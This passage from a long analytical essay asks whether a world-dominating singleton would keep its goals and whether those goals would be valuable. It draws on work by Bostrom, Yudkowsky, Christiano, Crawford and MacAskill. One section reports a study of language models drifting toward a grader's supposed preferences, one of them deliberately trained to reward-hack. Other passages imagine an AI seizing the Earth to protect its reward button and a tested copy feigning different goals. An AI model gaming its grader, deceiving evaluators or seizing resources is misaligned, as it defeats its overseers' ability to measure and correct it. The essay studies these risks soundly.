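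Sceptics answer that keeping one's goals is a handicap. An agent that wants its successors to share its goals has to check every new design, and may be reluctant to copy itself widely or try anything unfamiliar. Some religious people avoid learning things that might disturb their faith, and some young donors give their money away early because they fear they will stop wanting to. Both give up power or knowledge to protect what they value. An agent that is happy for any successor to have power can skip these precautions. One writer who takes this view thinks there is a more than 30% chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely.

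Carelessness has limits too. If an agent's successors turn out nothing like it, the agent gains nothing from their success. Selection should therefore favour some intermediate amount of care, as a small model shows. Its numbers are only illustrative. Two powers can each grow by 4% a year if they reinvest everything. The careless power counts any successor as its own. The careful power counts only those that share its goals, and without checks it would lose 1% of its resources each year to successors that had drifted. As in the protection example, each 1% of its output that it puts into checking divides this loss by *e*. If it puts a share *c* of its output into checks, the resources in faithful hands grow each year by

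growth = 4% × (1 − *c*) − 1% × *e*^(−100*c*)

This is highest when *c* is about 3.2%. At that level, the careful power still loses 0.04% of its resources to drift each year, because checking more thoroughly would slow its growth by more than it saved. It grows about 0.17 percentage points a year more slowly than the careless power. It is therefore about 16% smaller than the careless power after a century, 82% smaller after 1,000 years, and tens of millions of times smaller after 10,000 years.

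So in this model the careful power could easily win a contest lasting a century, but almost certainly not one lasting 10,000 years. If it did win, it could check much more thoroughly, because nobody would overtake it while it did so. Putting 10% of its output into checking would reduce the yearly drift to about one part in 2 million. A 10-billion-year plan requires a yearly drift of one part in 95 billion, which would take about 21% of output if checking stayed this effective.

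A singleton might therefore reach power with its goals mostly intact and then be able to protect them better than any competitor could. But it would have to start soon, because successors whose goals had already drifted would still be inside its borders, and some would be growing faster than the rest.

### How much selection would the winner have been through?

A short contest leaves little time for power to change hands. Suppose power-maximisers start with a millionth of the world's resources and grow by one percentage point a year more than everyone else. They would need about 1,400 years to own half. In a 30-year contest, their share would rise only to about 1.35 millionths. Even with an advantage of ten points a year, they would need about 140 years.

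The result is different if power-maximisers are common at the start. If they begin with a tenth of all resources and grow one percentage point a year faster than the others, they have about 13% after 30 years and half after 220. If each contestant's chance of becoming the singleton is proportional to its resources, these shares are also the chances that a power-maximiser wins. So if the contest is short, the winner's values depend mostly on what values the contestants had at the start.

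Those contestants may have been through much selection before the final contest began. Suppose one person in a thousand loves power above everything else, and reaching the top of a state takes ten promotions. If those who love power are twice as likely as the others to win each promotion, they will make up about half of the people who reach the top. A singleton founded by such people could have power-maximising goals even if the last struggle took only a few months. A machine would not have had such a career, though its designers might have had one and chosen its goals accordingly.

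According to Assadi, one reason competition has not reshaped human institutions more thoroughly is that technology has recently been changing so fast that a practice suited to one stage has little time to spread before the next stage arrives. Similarly, the complaint that generals always fight the last war makes sense only if the next war is different. Competition has not stopped many countries from restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks this probably makes them less competitive. If technology eventually stops advancing, selection will have much longer to favor competitive practices.

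Rapid change gives less protection against a general taste for growth, because that taste could help at every level of technology. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes the same point about intelligence, which, unlike a claw, is useful in many environments. Even if technology changed too fast for any particular military tradition or form of government to spread, power-maximising values might still do so.

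Selection also requires competitors with different values. If three machines that all want digits of pi compete, the winner will want digits of pi, unless the machines' goals change along the way. One set of values also need not be the strongest everywhere. Carlsmith remarks that a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. When strengths depend on circumstances like this, the winner may have won because of where and in what order the contestants met, and its values could be almost anything.

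The danger would be greatest in a contest that lasted a long time or involved many generations of rapidly copied minds, where the contestants had a wide range of values and could not reliably inspect their own goals. Bostrom's competing uploads would fit this description. A single machine that overtook everyone else within a year would have faced much less competition, but its training might still have changed its goals.

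### Evidence from training AI systems

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what an AI model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers use the score to teach the model something else, such as how to answer questions well. The model could instead learn to pursue the grader's approval, much as the baker came to care about the takings.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tests language models for this "reward-seeking". It is hard to detect because a model that seeks approval behaves identically to one that aims to do the task whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore trained models further on invented documents, giving them false beliefs about the grader that conflicted with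 what users or developers wanted. A simple conflict would be a user asking for short answers when the model believes the grader prefers long ones. The researchers then measured how often the models did what each side preferred.

The tendency to side with the grader generally rose throughout reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had been deliberately trained to reward-hack, which means getting high scores in ways the developers did not intend. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33% on average in the unmodified model and by 86% in the version trained to reward-hack.

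This is evidence that selecting for results can, within a single training run, move a system away from the intended goal and towards the measure of success. Years may therefore be a poor guide to how much selection a machine has been through, since training can fit many rounds of selection into a short time.

The result is much weaker evidence about whether a dominant system would want power. Approval from a grader differs from resources or control, and the experiment did not test whether the models had come to value either of those. The 86% figure comes from a model that researchers deliberately trained to cheat. The method also measures only what a model does, so it can't show whether the model wants reward for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as discouraging its developers from changing its other goals. Unlike the outcome of a struggle among world powers, a grader is something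 developers design and can replace.

Even so, a singleton that valued reward might accumulate as relentlessly as one that valued power. Land discusses an imagined machine that answers questions and wants people to press its reward button as often as possible. Once it is powerful enough, it converts the Earth into equipment for pressing the button billions of times a second and protecting it from every threat, including the eventual expansion of the Sun. It doesn't value territory for its own sake, but it can always use more to make the button a little safer.

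A singleton might also use a version of this experiment to find out what it really wants. It can't tell from its record of accumulation, but it could make a copy of itself that believed the world would end in 40 years. In the earlier example with linear value and a return of 2% a year, an agent should switch to spending when 50 years remain, so a copy with a final goal other than accumulation would start spending at once. A copy that kept building new equipment would probably value growth for its own sake. The test would fail if the copy suspected it was being tested, because a copy that wanted to keep its power would then have a good reason to pretend it had another goal.

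## Would its goals be anything humans value?

A copy that started spending at once would have a final goal other than growth, but other people might get nothing from its spending. A machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand would fit that description, and so would a ruler who wants his statue on every planet.

### Can a brilliant mind want something worthless?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, with some caveats, almost any final goal can go with high intelligence. This implies that nobody should count on an agent clever enough to rule the world to want something good. The thesis is only about which minds could exist, so it doesn't imply that worthless goals are likely, or that engineers could easily give a machine whichever goal they chose.

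The orthogonality thesis resembles David Hume's view that reason can tell people how to get what they want but cannot by itself make them want it. The main objection is that moral truths might be an exception. Suppose that fully understanding that cruelty is wrong makes anyone less inclined to be cruel. Then a mind that understood everything could not be cruel without being troubled by it, so very high intelligence would be incompatible with some goals.

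Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people in this way. Even if they do, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people might avoid learning moral facts that would lead them to act against their own interests, just as some people dislike hearing how much they ought to give to charity. An agent that wants to preserve its goals would have the same reason to avoid learning such facts. The objection may therefore rule out some possible minds, but it gives little assurance about the goals of a singleton that can choose what to study.

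### How much could a goal leave out?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that it would not be enough for designers to get most of a machine's goals right. He wrote that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human morality in detail, including the standards people use to revise their morals. In his view, human value has many parts, and losing one could spoil the rest. For example, a machine with every human value except the wish for variety might work out the best hour a person could have and repeat it for ever.

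Yudkowsky imagines a reader who finds this narrow-minded, because agents nothing like humans could fill a galaxy and find great interest in their own goals. He agrees that a good future might be incomprehensible to people today. But he thinks a universe interesting in this way would be a success, and would come about only if something in the machine's goals favoured it.

A better objection is that the damage depends on what kind of mistake the designers make. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust once the definition is complete. Suppose *U* measures everything humans value, and a machine maximises *U* + *W*, where *W* is an irrelevant goal that adds at most one unit. The machine will never give up more than one unit of *U* for *W*. If one unit of *U* is a small loss, the future will be good.

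This protects against some additions but not omissions. If *U* leaves out variety, the machine has no reason to provide any. An unlimited addition is also dangerous, because if *W* counts every paperclip equally, enough paperclips could outweigh everything in *U*. A reader of the same post replied that people can get plenty of something nobody is trying to maximise, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide. That is true, but such by-products aren't necessarily things anyone wants.

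Carlsmith notes that the theoretical arguments for the fragility of value also apply to differences between people. If a small error in a machine's goals could ruin the future by your standards, so could a small difference between your values and your neighbour's, if your neighbour had the power to reshape galaxies.

### Would patient altruists inherit the future?

Christiano was more hopeful in 2013. He thought a future could be good because people pursue their own interests or because some people deliberately try to make it good, and he expected deliberate effort to matter far more. Self-interest gives people little reason to create large numbers of happy lives or to make sure that new generations are capable of happiness. It might even lead to a world where nearly all resources support machines that feel nothing. He therefore thought altruists would produce most of the value even if they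 controlled only 1% of resources.

Christiano also expected people who care about the distant future to hold a growing share of wealth. They save more, may have more children, and use their political influence to shape institutions that will outlast them. Like Ramsey's thrifty families, they should eventually hold most of the wealth. He believed that humanity's long-term preferences were mostly altruistic, and that a successful bargain among them would produce a future perhaps ten times worse than his own ideal, but probably not a thousand times worse.

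Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, disputes every step of this argument. It models the spread of values with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (*f* − average *f*)

Here *x* is a group's share of the population and *f* is the rate at which its values spread. A group's share grows when its values spread faster than average. Suppose 1% of people are altruists who share Christiano's values and spread them at a rate of 1.5 a year, while everyone else cares only about the short term and has a rate of 1. Altruists then make up about 11% of the population after five years and 60% after ten.

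Now suppose that 0.2% of people start out as fanatics, such as ethnic supremacists, who also care about the distant future and whose values spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share peaks at about 20% after roughly eight years, when half the population are already fanatics, and then falls towards zero.

These figures are illustrations, and Crawford doubts that any group would keep such an advantage permanently. Careful, impartial altruism may appeal to people in peaceful times, while fanaticism often spreads in a crisis, when people want simple answers and a strong group identity. In another version of the model, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading very fast and shrink the rest of the time. The altruists grow steadily and eventually outnumber them all, even though one fanatical group is always growing faster.

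A group's influence also depends on more than its size. Altruists may reason better and compromise more, but fanatics are readier to seize power and silence opponents. People who care only about the short term can also shape the distant future, by building institutions that happen to last. They may act more boldly than altruists, who hesitate because they know how much could go wrong and are unsure about morality. Even if altruists gained sole control, they might build an AI that doesn't share their values, or lock in values they would later reject.

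Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future. The point about fanatics is the strongest objection to Christiano's argument, because a person can be patient in pursuit of almost anything. Selection for patience, like selection for power-maximising values, would also change little in a short contest.

### How narrow is the target?

Christiano's estimate of a tenfold loss assumes that a rough match between people's values is good enough. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that it probably isn't.

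The essays measure the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble. Extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. "Best feasible" means better than about 9,999 in 10,000 of the ways things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain would be as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. MacAskill calls anything above 0.5 "mostly great".

One candidate is what he calls common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live in freedom and great happiness, on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. Most people would probably call this mostly great, but on many moral views it could still miss nearly all the value a future could have. If the value of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing, a civilisation that stays in one solar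 system has almost no value compared with one that fills galaxies.

Advanced technology would also widen disagreements that matter little today. People who think only pleasant experience counts and people who also value friendship and knowledge can both support hospitals. Once engineers can design new kinds of mind, the first group may want machines in permanent bliss, and the second may think that a universe of such machines would lack almost everything of value. A society could also treat digital minds as property when they ought to have rights. These mistakes need not make the inhabitants unhappy, so they might never notice them.

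A simple model shows how a few mistakes could have such large effects. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The best future in a thousand scores about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good as that. With six factors, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.89, 0.99, 0.87 and 0.03 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02 because one score is so low.

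If value were the average of the factors, this last future would be more than three quarters as good as a perfect one. The model therefore depends on the assumption that a failure in one respect spoils the others. That seems right for consciousness, since a world where nobody feels anything gains little from being diverse. It is less obvious for diversity, because a billion similar happy lives still seem worth a good deal.

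If value increases in proportion to resources, the target is even narrower. Probes could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. How a singleton used each galaxy would also matter, because the best uses may be far better than ordinary good ones. MacAskill cites a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds nobody has built, but the range of possible minds is so large that an agent who chose among them for reasons other than their value would be unlikely to choose the best.

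### What is 1% of the resources worth?

Suppose a singleton gives 1% of its resources to good ends and uses the rest in ways that do neither good nor harm. If value is linear, this achieves 1% of what was possible. But value might instead rise towards a ceiling, for example according to the formula

value = 1 − *e*^(−100 × share)

With a share of 1%, the exponent is −1 and the value is about 63% of the ceiling.

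A ceiling makes this difference only if the singleton can get close to it with a small part of its resources. If we replace the 100 in the formula with 1, the singleton gets only 63% of the way to the ceiling by using the whole universe, and the curve is nearly straight. The table compares the three cases, with each figure given as a percentage of what the singleton would achieve by giving everything to good ends.

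| Share given to good ends | Linear value | Low ceiling (100) | High ceiling (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 5% | 99% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 62% |

These differences affect which risks are worth taking. Suppose people with good values can either accept a guaranteed 1% of resources or enter a contest in which they have a one in ten chance of controlling all of them and otherwise get nothing. If value rises in proportion to resources, the contest is worth ten times as much as the guarantee. With a low ceiling on value, the guarantee is worth 63% of the maximum and the contest 10%.

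MacAskill doubts that value has a low ceiling. If the total value of the universe is limited, and distant aliens already contribute to it, humanity can change that total only slightly. Over so small a range, value would be almost linear, with each additional happy life adding about as much as the last. For the ceiling to matter in practice, it would have to apply to humanity's own contribution, which seems to make the importance of a happy life depend on who brought it about.

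A low ceiling also creates a problem if the singleton does any harm. Suppose 99% of resources go to good ends and 1% to harmful ones, such as creating suffering. If value is linear and good and harm count equally, the total is 98% of the maximum. With a low ceiling, the total depends on when we subtract the harm. If we subtract it before applying the curve, the total is almost 100%. If we apply the curve to the good and the harm separately, the good is worth about 100% and the harm −63%, so the total is 37%.

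MacAskill finds it more natural to count goods and harms separately, since a second galaxy of happy people doesn't seem to cancel the suffering in a third. But he shows that this makes a mostly great future hard to achieve. Suppose the ceiling on value is so low that a common-sense utopia around one star reaches half of it, and harm counts in the same way. One star's worth of harm among the 10²² stars within reach would then keep the future from being mostly great. Someone who thinks a small share of resources is nearly enough should therefore worry a great deal about how the singleton uses the rest.

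### Could people agree, or trade?

Even if few possible futures are good, people might reach one by aiming for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers look for the arrangements that can. Forethought asks whether people with enough time and good advice would come to agree on what makes a future good and want to bring such a future about.

People agree about a lot, but mainly about things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. They have also done little moral reflection so far, and their values could move far apart as they do more. Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people might choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do, or ignore unwelcome advice.

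If objective moral truths exist, they may be so strange that people who learn them feel no wish to act on them. If they don't exist, careful thinkers have no common answer to reach. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is and which physical structures produce the most of it before they could share a goal.

Forethought thinks trade is more promising. A rich collector can acquire most of the surviving Roman coins that show Julius Caesar, because he cares about them more than their owners do. Groups with different moral views could gain in the same way. People who want common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and those who want as much happiness as possible could take the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it hoped for. Two groups might also share the same resources, for example by creating minds that are both blissful and wise.

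Trade helps much less when two groups both value resources linearly, because each wants to use every galaxy in one very particular way. Similar values can even make trade harder. For example, two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he would have been better off if she had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to those who do.

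The worst case is that some people carry out their threats. In the example above, using 1% of resources for harm cut the value of the future by nearly two thirds if good and harm count separately. If value is linear, the loss is smaller, but it grows if harm weighs more than good. MacAskill roughly estimates that suffering should weigh four to ten times as much as happiness. At ten times, using 1% of resources for harm reduces the total value to 89%. A singleton could try to ban threats, but Forethought isn't sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably did so, or that it would last.

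After considering most of these arguments, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5–10% of that of the best feasible future. His earlier estimate was below 1%. These figures are personal judgements, but he raised his estimate because of the arguments about agreement and trade.

### A dictator, a broad order and a machine

The arguments so far apply differently to different kinds of singleton. Suppose one person in a hundred would use cosmic resources well and everyone else would waste them harmlessly. A world dictator chosen at random then has a 1% chance of using them well, so the expected value is 1% whether value is linear or has a low ceiling. If a broad human order instead divides resources equally, 1% of them is certain to go to good ends. That share is worth 1% if value is linear, but 63% if it has a low ceiling. So before any trade, someone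 with linear value has no reason to prefer the broad order to the random dictator.

People who love power are more likely than others to become dictators. Even so, some readers of drafts of Forethought's essay thought that a dictator with good advice would probably work out what is valuable and pursue it. Another hopeful argument is that a dictator would soon run out of things to buy for himself. After paying for palaces and a very long life, he could spend almost everything left on doing good, even if he cared about it only a little.

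But some selfish desires have no limit. A dictator might always want another thousand years of bliss, more copies of himself, or more galaxies to own. The closest evidence of how much he would give away comes from billionaires. They hold about $16 trillion, which would earn perhaps $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. A dictator who gave 6% of his resources to the right ends would achieve 6% of the possible value if value grows in proportion to resources, but over 99% if value has a low ceiling.

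A broad order can do better than equal division because its members can trade. Most people today don't have linear wants, meaning they don't value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. Those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Forethought guesses that if one person in a hundred is an altruist, altruists might make up a tenth of those with roughly linear wants. If everyone without such wants were content with a comfortable life near home, the altruists could end up with about 10% of the distant galaxies. That advantage would shrink if great wealth led more people to develop unlimited wants. A majority could also ban what a minority values most, and the members could threaten one another.

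An AI whose goals were set badly might leave nobody to trade with, and the outcome would depend on the mistake its designers had made. Little would be lost if it had the right values plus a small, limited extra goal, but there might be nothing good at all if it lacked one essential value or if its only goal was to protect its reward button. Even a faint concern for humans could help, because leaving them the solar system would take only one star in 10²². If value has a ceiling as low as the one in MacAskill's example, that star could provide more than half of all achievable value, provided the AI did no harm elsewhere, but it would provide almost none if value grows in proportion to resources.

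Forethought thinks a narrow target weakens the common assumption that any human ruler would come much closer to good values than an AI would. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead different people to the same very specific future, so for good values to win, they probably need something that would also attract other kinds of mind, such as unusually strong arguments. This narrows the gap between a human ruler and an AI for someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources. The argument matters much less if value has a low ceiling, because a human ruler would probably keep at least some people alive and well.

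### Would a world of power-maximisers be worthless?

A singleton might want nothing except power. People often picture the result as a universe of mindless machines, like the society in Bostrom's story of the outsourcers. Carlsmith asked in his 2025 talk whether such a future would be so bleak.

Power-maximisers would still have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that understands itself and its surroundings is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness, though Carlsmith stresses that nobody knows whether this is true. He is less hopeful about pleasure, though it might come with getting what one wants, and about beauty, since the things they would build, such as missiles, are not especially beautiful. They would have reason to cooperate with equals, because cooperation is useful, but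 that would not give them a reason to be kind to the weak.

Forethought adds that people who want something only as a means usually produce less of it than people who want it for its own sake. Someone who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than someone who wants as many books as possible. Similarly, a power-maximiser would gather knowledge only while it was useful.

Even so, a future can be far worse than the best possible one and still contain a lot of value. Suppose a world of power-maximisers achieved, by accident, a millionth of what the best use of all 10²² stars would achieve. If value is proportional to the resources used well, that world loses 99.9999% of the possible value but is as good as one that devotes 10¹⁶ stars entirely to good ends. It would be good overall only if its suffering didn't outweigh these accidental benefits, and competition could produce suffering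 on the same scale. Carlsmith thinks such a world might turn out all right, but is likely enough to be very bad that people shouldn't simply let it happen.

He was mostly describing a world of many competitors, and some of his reasons for hope depend on those competitors. For example, he suggests that constant adaptation might keep such a world as varied as an ecosystem. A single power-maximiser would have nobody to adapt to and no equals to cooperate with. It could fill every galaxy with copies of one efficient design, and whether anything in that universe had an inner life would depend on whether the design needed one. But it would also have no wars to fight, and so less reason to create minds that suffer in them.
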